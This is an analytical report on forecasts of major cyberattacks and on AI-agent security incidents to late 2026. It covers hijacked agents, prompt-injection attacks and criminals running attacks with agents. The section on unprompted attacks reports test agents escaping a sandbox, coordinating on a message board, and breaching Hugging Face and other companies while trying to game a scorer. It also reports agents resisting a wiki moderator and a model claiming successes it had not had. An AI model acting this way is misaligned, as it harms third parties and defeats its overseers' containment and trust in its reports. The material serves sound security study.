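Several Metaculus questions opened in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when many people still feared what Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) calls a cyber "kill strike". *Will critical US infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks before 2023?* (2022) attracted the most forecasters, followed by the equivalent question about Europe, *Will critical EU or UK infrastructure be successfully attacked by Russian cyberattacks*. Two others covered harm from attacks by anyone: *Will any single cyberattack in 2022 result in damages over $10 billion?* (2022) and *Will a cyberattack directly cause one or more deaths in 2022?* Another, *Will it become public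 that the United States launched a cyber attack* (2022), concerned American hacking. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, asked about a Russian cyberattack that killed people in a NATO country in *Between 4 March 2022 and 4 September 2022, will a NATO member* (2022).

Questions about AI followed in 2023. Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) set a high threshold. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), about large language models, set a low one. The prediction-market site Manifold uses the same low threshold in *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way*. The two most recent questions are Good Judgment Open's *Will the US publicly accuse Iran of committing an act of cyberwar* (2025) and *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025),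 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme.

| Platform | What had to happen | Forecasters | Final probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One attack in 2022 costs more than $10 billion | 61 | 1% | No |
| Metaculus | A cyberattack directly causes at least one death in 2022 | 59 | 16% | No |
| Metaculus | A Russian cyberattack on critical US infrastructure succeeds before 2023 | 440 | 1% | No |
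| Metaculus | The same for the EU or Britain | 378 | 1% | No |
| Metaculus | A US cyberattack on Russian hackers' infrastructure, between January and April 2022, becomes public | 50 | 6% | No |
| Good Judgment Open | A NATO state accuses Russia of a cyberattack that killed at least five people there, March to September 2022 | 170 | 3.85% | No |
| Metaculus | An infrastructure disaster costs a G20 country over $1 billion before 2025, and an AI cyberattack widely gets the blame | 82 | 0.5% | No |
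| Metaculus | Before 2025, an attack that relies on an LLM kills someone, does $10 million of damage, or stops a hospital, government facility or large company from functioning | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| Good Judgment Open | The US government accuses Iran of a destructive cyberattack on critical US infrastructure, June to December 2025 | 58 | 11% | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A state's AI-enabled attack disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

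The forecasters look excellent by the Brier scores in the table, which average below 0.005. The worst is 0.026, for the question about deaths.

### Why the final figures flatter forecasters

The final probability is the last one before a question closes, when hardly any time is left for the event to happen. If the risk of an attack is steady and comes to 12% over a year, the right forecast with a month to go and no attack so far is about 1%, even though nobody has learned anything about the attackers. Metaculus at one point showed the LLM question at 10%. That forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.000016 for the final forecast of 0.4%.

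For five of the ten questions, we can get a better figure by working backwards from the crowd's score to the steady forecast that would have earned it. Metaculus publishes this score, averaged over the whole time a question was open, using the tournament's formula multiplied by 100. The crowd scored 69.6 on the question about a $10 billion attack, so 1 + log₂(p) = 0.696 and p = 0.81. This is the probability of no attack, so the equivalent forecast of an attack was 19%.

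| Question | Published score | Equivalent steady forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack costing over $10 billion | 69.6 | 19% | 1% |
| Death directly caused | 35.5 | 36% | 16% |
| Russian attack on US infrastructure | 59.6 | 24% | 1% |
| Russian attack on EU or UK infrastructure | 50.2 | 29% | 1% |
| AI disaster costing over $1 billion | 95.1 | 3% | 0.5% |

For most of 2022, the crowd was much more worried than in its final forecasts. The final forecasts for all ten questions add up to 0.45 expected events, which gives a 62% chance of no events if the questions were independent. Using the steady forecasts for these five questions instead raises the total to about 1.4 and lowers that chance to about 21%. The questions weren't quite independent, since several depended on how Russia behaved in the same war. This is weak evidence that the crowd was too worried, which the tournament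 also suggests.

### Why strict criteria favour no

A question can also resolve no even though something very like the event happened. The question about deaths in 2022 required a cyberattack to cause a death "directly". The American study of ransomware in hospitals estimated 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or roughly seven to eleven a year. If attacks in 2022 were about as deadly, somebody probably did die because of one, but no doctor or court could have identified the patient in time to settle the question. Forecasters who gave a 36% chance may therefore have been right to take the risk seriously, even though the question resolved no.

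The Iran question excluded attacks that manipulated water systems without causing deaths and substantial injury. A repeat of the November 2023 attack, in which hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards tampered with equipment at a Pennsylvania water authority, wouldn't have counted. The question also required the US government to make a public accusation, so an attack that the government kept quiet about wouldn't have counted either.

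Secrecy may also have affected how the question about American hacking resolved. On 1 June 2022 General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, told Sky News that his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. He didn't give dates or targets, and a month later Metaculus resolved the question as no.

The outcome of the LLM question is more surprising because its threshold was so low. In early 2024 fraudsters stole about $25 million from the engineering company Arup by imitating its executives on a video call. The loss was well over the question's $10 million threshold and AI made the fraud possible, but the AI used to fake the video wasn't a language model.

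RAND's question about a cyberattack by a state set a low threshold for damage. Two hours without service or a loss of $1 million could be enough, and AI-written phishing emails counted as use of AI. But AI also had to play a substantial part, a credible source had to blame a state, and the disruption had to be in one of 19 listed countries. The rules named Poland as a country that would not count, and later that month hackers attacked Poland's energy system.

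### The attack on Poland

Another RAND question did cover Poland. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 18 months, will a Russian government cyber attack occur* (2024) asked about an attack on a NATO country's energy or transport that had a "kinetic effect", meaning physical damage or casualties. Its examples included damage to equipment and shutdowns of power grids. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that each forecast covered the 18 months after it was made, and that the crowd's forecast was 6% in early December 2025.

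Within weeks, a wave of Russian cyberattacks hit energy facilities across Poland, McDonnell (2026) reported in *Europe should brace for Russian energy attacks, ex-CIA analyst says*. The attackers tried to destroy data and to cut communication between renewable-energy equipment and the companies that distribute power. They didn't cause widespread disruption, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026), which reported that Britain and the EU formally blamed Russia's security service in July 2026. In August, Money.pl's *Tak zatrzymali turbinę w polskiej elektrociepłowni. Pierwszy taki atak. Jest raport* (2026) reported that Poland's national computer emergency team had found that the hackers stopped a turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

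The answer to RAND's question should probably be yes. The criteria list shutdowns as well as damage, so a turbine that stopped without being damaged should still count. After the question closed on 1 January 2026, an administrator had still not decided it. RAND has since ended the programme, and RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that the programme scored 298 of its 409 published questions. An average over the scored questions can leave out awkward cases like this one.

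If the answer is yes, a forecast of 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, far worse than any in the table of ten. That doesn't make it a bad forecast, since events with a 6% chance should happen about one time in 17. But this was the crowd's clearest chance to foresee a real attack on infrastructure, and forecasters gave it about the same probability as some of the attacks that didn't happen.

Crowds do much better with trends. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) asked for the number of victims in August 2025, and 122 forecasters ended with a probability of 82% on the correct range, 450 to 549. They had the counts from earlier years, and the August 2024 count of 449 was a very good guide. The 82% also overstates how well they forecast, because the question stayed open until 1 September, when August was already over.

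Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Some didn't extend the existing trend, and many expected AI companies not to publish high scores. Forecasters can therefore overestimate the risk of attacks in a given year and still be too slow to notice that attackers' tools are improving.

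### How much quiet years can tell us

Most of the settled questions had short deadlines, which makes a "no" more likely. Questions with longer deadlines may turn out differently. While some of the AI questions were still open, Metaculus forecasters gave a 48% chance that China would carry out a cyberattack on Taiwan's electricity infrastructure before 2030. That forecast is bolder than any in the table, and nobody can score it until 2030 unless such an attack happens sooner.

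Even a long run of quiet years barely separates some rival views. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophic attack at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰ = 90% for the first and 0.97¹⁰ = 74% for the second. Dividing one by the other shows how strongly ten quiet years favour the first forecaster, which is only about 1.2 to 1. The same calculation works for larger disagreements:

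| Rival estimates of the yearly risk | After 10 quiet years | After 35 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 3% | 1.2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1% against 10% | 2.6 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 1% against 33% | 52 to 1 | about a million to 1 |

If someone repeated Bridgewater's one-in-three forecast every year and nothing happened, the forecast would soon look too high. But a government deciding how much to spend on its power grid may care a great deal whether the annual risk is 1% or 3%, and it would take about 147 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the higher figure by 3 to 1, which would offset the evidence from about 54 years without one.

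## What has happened with AI agents so far

AI agents came into wide use only in 2025, so their record covers about two years. In one campaign during that time, people used agents to break into about a hundred companies. Agents under test have also broken into companies that nobody told them to attack. Hijacked agents have done much less damage, and the largest well-documented theft through a hijacked agent is about $106,000.

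### Hijacked agents

On 18 March 2025 an outsider got into the control panel of aixbt, an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency on X and had access to a wallet. The intruder queued two false requests, and the agent sent away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The developer confirmed the loss and said that nobody had manipulated the model itself. The case counts as an agent compromise because an outsider steered an agent that someone else ran, but a thief with access to the control panel of an ordinary payment program could have done the same.

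Coding assistants are more tempting targets because they run commands on machines that hold passwords and source code. In July 2025 a hacker slipped an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources into an official release of the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Programmers had installed the extension nearly a million times. Amazon said that a mistake in the hacker's addition stopped it from working and that no customer lost anything.

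A month later hackers tampered with Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. Their code used any AI assistants it found on a programmer's machine to help search for passwords and keys. The security firm GitGuardian counted more than 2,300 stolen secrets. The hackers were already running their own code on these machines, so the assistants saved them some effort but weren't how they got in.

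In February 2026 a hijacked AI agent apparently did give an attacker access to a company's systems. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports from strangers. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report could steer this agent and expose the keys Cline used to publish its software. Days later somebody used a stolen key to publish an altered version, which users downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, but did no known damage. The incident is still worrying because a stranger's text seems to have led to unwanted software on thousands of other people's computers.

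Many attacks on AI software don't involve a hijacked agent. In April 2026, according to the public list *awesome ai agent attacks*, three releases of Xinference, a program for running AI models, contained code that stole passwords and keys. People had downloaded the program more than 600,000 times. The attackers didn't steer any agent, and they could have done the same with any popular program.

The theft from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 is by far the largest case. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held access tokens, digital keys that opened its clients' customer databases. Between 8 and 18 August, hackers used stolen tokens to copy data from those databases. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected, and Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security, confirmed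 that they were among them. The case is also the hardest to classify, because the hackers used the tokens to open the databases themselves and never made the chat agent do anything.

Reports from China suggest many smaller cases. OECD's *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026), a summary written by an AI system from press coverage, mentions stolen credit cards, hijacked accounts and data breaches involving OpenClaw and similar agents. It calls the harm significant but gives no figure. It is fair evidence that people have lost money this way, but very weak evidence of how much.

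In the most recent case, the outsider was, unusually, a large company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought the agents' operating instructions and data from users' machines. Alibaba described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. If any agent complied, that would count as a hijacking under NIST's test. No financial loss is known.

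### Demonstrations and attempts

Researchers have shown far more ways to hijack agents than criminals are known to have used. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not harmed any customers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory.

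A demonstration shows that a hijack is possible with the settings the researchers chose, but not how many owners use those settings or whether a criminal could make enough money from it to be worth the effort. Lists of incidents don't always separate demonstrations from real attacks. *Incidents Index*, which describes its contents as recorded attacks, includes a 2024 case in which Slack's AI assistant could leak messages from private channels. But researchers found that flaw, and Slack said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to access customers' data.

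Criminals have begun trying to compromise AI agents. In July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A month later Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. In October Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, described an attack that used an instruction file that coding agents routinely read.

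These reports are better evidence of attackers' intent than the demonstrations are, but they aren't evidence of losses. Hidden text on a website earns its author nothing unless an agent that controls a wallet reads it and follows it.

### Attacks that people ran with agents

Criminals have benefited much more from using AI agents to hack than from attacking the agents themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000.

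The best-known case followed in November. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It said the group had broken into a small number of them. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) recorded that AI did 80 to 90% of the hacking work and that the breaches had occurred.

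The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the tasks, and people kept the most important ones, such as choosing the targets and deciding at a few points whether to go further. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists a press report on the campaign with "still required a ton of human work" in its headline. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see what its own model did but didn't name the victims.

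By autumn 2026, attacks by AI agents required much less human work. On 25 September a hacker set agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, and over the next few weeks they broke into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, the engine maker Cummins and the appliance maker SharkNinja. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a Reuters report based on security researchers' work. The hacker did nothing more after giving the agents their task and spent about $5,000 on AI models, or roughly $50 for each company breached. At that price, success in about one attempt in 12 is a very good rate, though it would be poor for a human team paid by the hour.

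OpenCode's founder says an AI agent attacked the coding platform for 48 hours straight in October. Forlini reports that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. Other thieves steal the keys to companies' AI accounts to run models at the companies' expense. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes both this kind of theft and the use of AI tools to speed up attacks. The thief takes only computing power and doesn't steer anybody's agent, though the theft can look like an agent compromise because the stolen account is with an AI service.

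Governments have confirmed some cases. Switzerland reported its first five attacks with AI agents in November. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). This doesn't imply an 80% success rate, because attacks that fail early often go unnoticed. A break-in at an infrastructure operator also doesn't mean that any service stopped.

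Two other cases show that the method has spread. The security company TrendAI analysed operations that used 44 AI agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent that was looking for keys to its cloud account, but The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks obtained such keys at two other companies.

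In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre thought AI agents had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but had not used any new weaknesses. It named Artex, a free tool built to test companies' defences, as the one getting the most attention.

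### Attacks that nobody ordered

The most serious unprompted agent attack so far hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, on computers that should have had no internet access. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises. Agents that were stuck on these found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet through flaws in a shared service, and searched for solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

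Between 10 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, first using login details that its users had left exposed online and then exploiting flaws in the systems themselves. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also used the accounts or software of customers at two other companies as staging posts.

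METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents most often joined to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Most agents had already obtained an answer by cheating and thought the scorer would reject it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

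Some agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised a problem. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems, and a third then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles a hijack, except that the instruction came from another agent instead of an outsider.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be hacking, but not hacking Hugging Face. In its first statement, quoted by Moyo (2026) in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The attack may therefore tell us little about an agent that books flights. But some of the earlier incidents began with ordinary work. On 8 May an agent with a spreadsheet to fill in couldn't open some linked files, and it tried to break out through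 the same shared service. Five days later another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed key to look for a missing protein file. Neither agent had been given a hacking exercise, and neither did any known harm.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events and an attacker the company couldn't identify. Hugging Face had found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or the software it distributes. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Until then, the intrusion looked like an agent-run attack. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym test on 27 June, but the staff on duty saw no need to stop the test.

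Both companies confirm the break-in, so the basic facts are in little doubt. The evidence on its extent is less independent. METR and Redwood Research looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how much the agents had compromised. The figures on that come from the companies, although OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

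Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reported that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove them. The target was less valuable than a company's servers, but volunteers who run a small site have few ways to deal with thousands of unwanted edits.

Other developers had similar accidents. An entry dated 30 July 2026 in AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company. A real company had a matching web address, and the model reportedly broke into its systems. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* reports that Meta confirmed one of its models had breached another organisation during a test, after a wrong setting gave the model internet access. Both count as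 unprompted attacks because nobody meant to target the real organisations. Anthropic's case is better evidence of careless preparation than of misbehaviour by the agent, which may have thought it was following its instructions.

The classification can depend heavily on one person's word, as it does for the October breach at WorkOS, which sells login and other services to software developers. Someone retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool, and on 4 November Arghire listed the breach among several AI-linked hacks. Two days later WorkOS said that a security researcher had come forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the researcher had been running tests with Artex, the tool that criminals favour, when the agent escaped from its test environment. This may well be true, and coming forward counts in the researcher's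 favour, but a hacker trying to avoid prosecution could tell the same story.

### What the counts of incidents measure

The fullest public count is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that lists cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
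| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The site grades the evidence for each of its 289 entries. It calls 146 "confirmed", meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as records of what they typed. Another 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the attackers' code. The other 33 are "suspected", meaning that the evidence is thin or second-hand, including attackers' own boasts. The site found only one independent publisher for 201 of the entries.

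Most of these attacks didn't involve agents. The early entries are mainly frauds with cloned voices and faces, such as the fake video call at Arup, or cases where hackers asked ChatGPT for help. The AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 of the 289 cases, and partly on its own in another 67. The aixbt theft is graded "strong" but listed as an attack in which AI assisted a human. The totals therefore don't measure how often outsiders hijack agents.

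The site's counts also don't show exactly how fast AI-assisted attacks are growing, because they cover published reports, which the site describes as "not the same as what happened". There are several reasons to think reports have risen faster than attacks.

Miessler (2026) says in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built his list in the few weeks before 18 November 2026. Someone searching then would find the previous month's news more easily than a short report from early 2024, which may have disappeared or never used the words people now search for.

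The count also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 come from a single announcement in February, when OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-backed groups that had used ChatGPT, and three more come from an OpenAI report in October. If OpenAI had published neither, the 2024 count would have been 19 and the next year's growth would have looked even steeper, with no change in what the attackers did. Anthropic began regular reports of this kind only in 2025.

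Investigators have also learned to look for AI. In 2023 few would have asked whether a language model had written a piece of malware, but in 2026 it's one of the first things journalists want to know. General interest in AI has grown too. The OECD says that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its monitor covers all kinds of AI incidents, not only hacking, but its data show how more AI news can lead to more incident reports even if AI is no more dangerous than before.

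*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported in February that CrowdStrike had found AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. On Miessler's list, they almost tripled between 2024 and 2025. The difference is in the direction we'd expect if reports were growing faster than attacks, but it proves little because CrowdStrike counts attacks differently and sells protection against them.

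Even so, the rise is probably real. The British centre, which hears from victims directly, also saw an increase. The change in the kind of attack is stronger evidence than the change in the total. AI did some of the attack work in 45% of the cases reported in 2026, up from none of the 27 reported in 2024. More thorough searching alone wouldn't easily explain that, although an attack by an autonomous agent is more newsworthy than a phishing email written by a chatbot.

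The list also certainly leaves out many attacks, so the true number is higher than 289. Victims often keep quiet, and hackers who use AI carefully may leave no trace of it. But the number of attacks may well be growing more slowly than it appears from the list.

### Whether a major agent compromise has happened

No known event of any of the three kinds has killed anyone, destroyed equipment or cost tens of billions of dollars, so none comes close to the catastrophes that Panetta and Pew described. Two lower thresholds are more useful here. Johansmeyer's list requires $800 million in losses and many victims. The threshold in the Metaculus question about language models was $10 million of damage.

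The victims of the larger attacks haven't published total losses, but the MOVEit theft allows a rough estimate. It affected about 2,700 organisations, and Johansmeyer put its cost at $1 billion, or about $370,000 per organisation. At that average, the theft from Drift's 700 clients would have cost about $260 million, and the autumn 2026 campaign against 100 companies about $37 million. Both estimates are probably high, as is the $1 billion.

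| Event | Kind | Loss | $10 million | $800 million and many victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aixbt, March 2025 | Agent compromise | $106,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Borderline | Perhaps $260 million | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Cline, February 2026 | Agent compromise | None known | Fails | Fails |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unprompted agent attack | Unknown | Unclear | Fails: few victims |
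| German wiki, reported September 2026 | Unprompted agent attack | None known | Fails | Fails |
| About 100 companies, autumn 2026 | Agent-run attack | Perhaps $37 million | Probably passes | Probably fails |

Whether a major agent compromise has already happened therefore depends on Drift. The theft would have cost $10 million in total if each organisation lost about $14,000 on average, and a company can easily spend that much finding out what was stolen and replacing its passwords. A total of $800 million would require an average of more than $1.1 million each, which seems unlikely because much of the stolen data was business contact details and customer-support messages.

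Leaving out Drift, no publicly known agent compromise has been major by either standard, and the largest documented loss would have to be almost 100 times as big to reach even the lower one. Leaving Drift out makes more sense because the hackers would have gained the same access from any program that held those keys, whether or not it used AI. If the theft of an agent's keys does count as an agent compromise, and the threshold is $10 million, then Drift was the first major one, in August 2025.

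There may be larger cases that aren't public. If someone hid instructions in an invoice and a firm's agent paid it, the firm's records would show an ordinary payment to a supplier. The firm might report a fraud without finding out that an outsider had steered its agent.

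## Whether AI agents make the old record a poor guide

Nearly all the losses on record come from attacks on ordinary software that happened before companies let AI agents read their mail and pay their bills. That record is still a fair guide to why people attack and how victims recover, but it is a worse guide to how many victims one attack can reach, because many agents now run on a few models, any of which may treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Several people who expect agents to cause a new kind of disaster have set deadlines for their predictions, and the first of these are now arriving.

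### The Challenger argument

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage easier for managers to accept. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection, applied the idea to AI in 2025. He argues that companies treat unreliable model output as reliable. Because most tasks go well, they gradually drop human checks and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". His best-known supporter is the programmer Simon Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Willison (2025) wondered whether anyone would care about the problem until an attack did real economic harm.

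The shuttle's record shows how little a run of successes can prove. The shuttles flew safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. By the time they retired in 2011, two of 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about one in 68. At that level of risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 70%, so those flights were very weak evidence that the seals were safe. A programmer whose agent has finished 24 jobs without wiping the computer has similarly weak evidence that the agent is safe. Agents as a group have finished many millions of jobs, which is much better evidence about accidents. But hardly anyone was trying to hijack them during those jobs, so their record is weak evidence about attacks.

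There is now some direct evidence that people relax in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own code, but that doesn't explain why they stopped fewer commands later in a session.

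The argument's weakness is that it can explain any quiet period as luck. The near misses also fit both views. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cited an Axios report that AI companies had recorded tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of which were not known to have caused harm. Rehberger could compare these incidents to the damaged seals, while a sceptic could say they show how rarely a misbehaving agent hurts anyone.

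In January, Willison (2026) wrote in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that "we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security" and expected it within a year. He thought the worst version would be a worm that spread by prompt injection from one programmer's computer to the next, through the software packages they publish. He admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen".

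Willison didn't say how bad the attack had to be, but his later posts give some idea. In March he wrote about the hijack of Cline's bug-sorting agent, which led to unwanted software on thousands of computers. On 20 May Willison (2026) called the disaster one "that we still haven't seen", so he evidently thought the Cline attack too small to count. By 8 August, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into real companies. Willison (2026) still treated his prediction as open that day, which was consistent because no outsider had hijacked those agents, and wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, his prediction has not come true.

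The same January list also predicted, more hopefully, that programmers would finally solve "sandboxing", which means running code in a sealed-off space where it can't do damage. That would have made the disaster less likely, but in August Willison was still looking for a productive way to run his own agents in a sandbox.

### Predictions with deadlines

The research and advisory firm Forrester made a prediction that is easier to check. It said in *Predictions 2026* that a company's use of AI agents would cause a public breach in 2026 and that employees would lose their jobs over it. On most readings, the first half has come true. Cline's case arguably qualifies, and so does one at Meta, noted by Willison in June, in which hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking an AI support agent to link them to a new email address. Neither case is known to have led to a dismissal, so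 the full prediction has not yet come true. It may also come true without the public knowing, since companies seldom announce why they dismissed someone.

Forrester set no minimum size for the breach, although other predictions on its list had numbers, such as quantum security taking more than 5% of security budgets. News coverage made the prediction vaguer. Paddy Harrington, the analyst behind it, meant a company's own agents going wrong, but the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) called it an "agentic AI-powered breach", which sounds like an attack run by agents. Attackers had already carried out several of those by the end of 2025.

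The State of AI Report, a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. In 2025 it predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Its *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* set strict criteria before the result was known. A specific attack had to cause an urgent session. A scheduled debate would not count, because the Security Council had already held one in September 2025.

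No such emergency session took place. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still graded the prediction as "partial", because AI risks had come before the Security Council again on 23 September 2026, but by the report's own criteria it was a miss. One lenient grade barely changes the overall record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, and most forecasters don't publish every miss. But this seems to be the only one of those 69 predictions that was about a cyberattack, so the 48% hit rate is hardly any guide to whether the next prediction about one will come true.

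Two of the predictions for the coming year are also about security, though neither requires an outsider to hijack anyone's agent. One is that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a leading lab's closed model. The other is that an agent will copy itself out of its environment and keep running after the original is shut down.

Some predictions are too vague to be judged right or wrong. O'Reilly's *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When* is as open-ended as the central banker's "only a matter of time". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the research firm Gartner predicted in March 2025 that within two years agents would halve the time attackers need to hijack an exposed account, but the magazine gives no starting figure to compare with. According to Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*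 on the security news site CyberScoop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". If no such network appears in that time, the prediction still won't have been proved wrong, because Amodei said only that agents could build one.

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by 5 December 2026 |
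|---|---|---|
| Willison: a "Challenger disaster" in coding-agent security | End of 2026 | Unmet so far |
| Forrester: a company's agents cause a public breach, and employees are dismissed | End of 2026 | Breach met, dismissals unmet so far |
| State of AI Report: an attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | October 2026 | Unmet |
| State of AI Report: an AI-led attack steals a closed model's weights | 2027 report | Open |
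| State of AI Report: an agent copies itself and outlives the original | 2027 report | Open |
| Gartner: agents halve the time needed to hijack accounts | March 2027 | Too vague |
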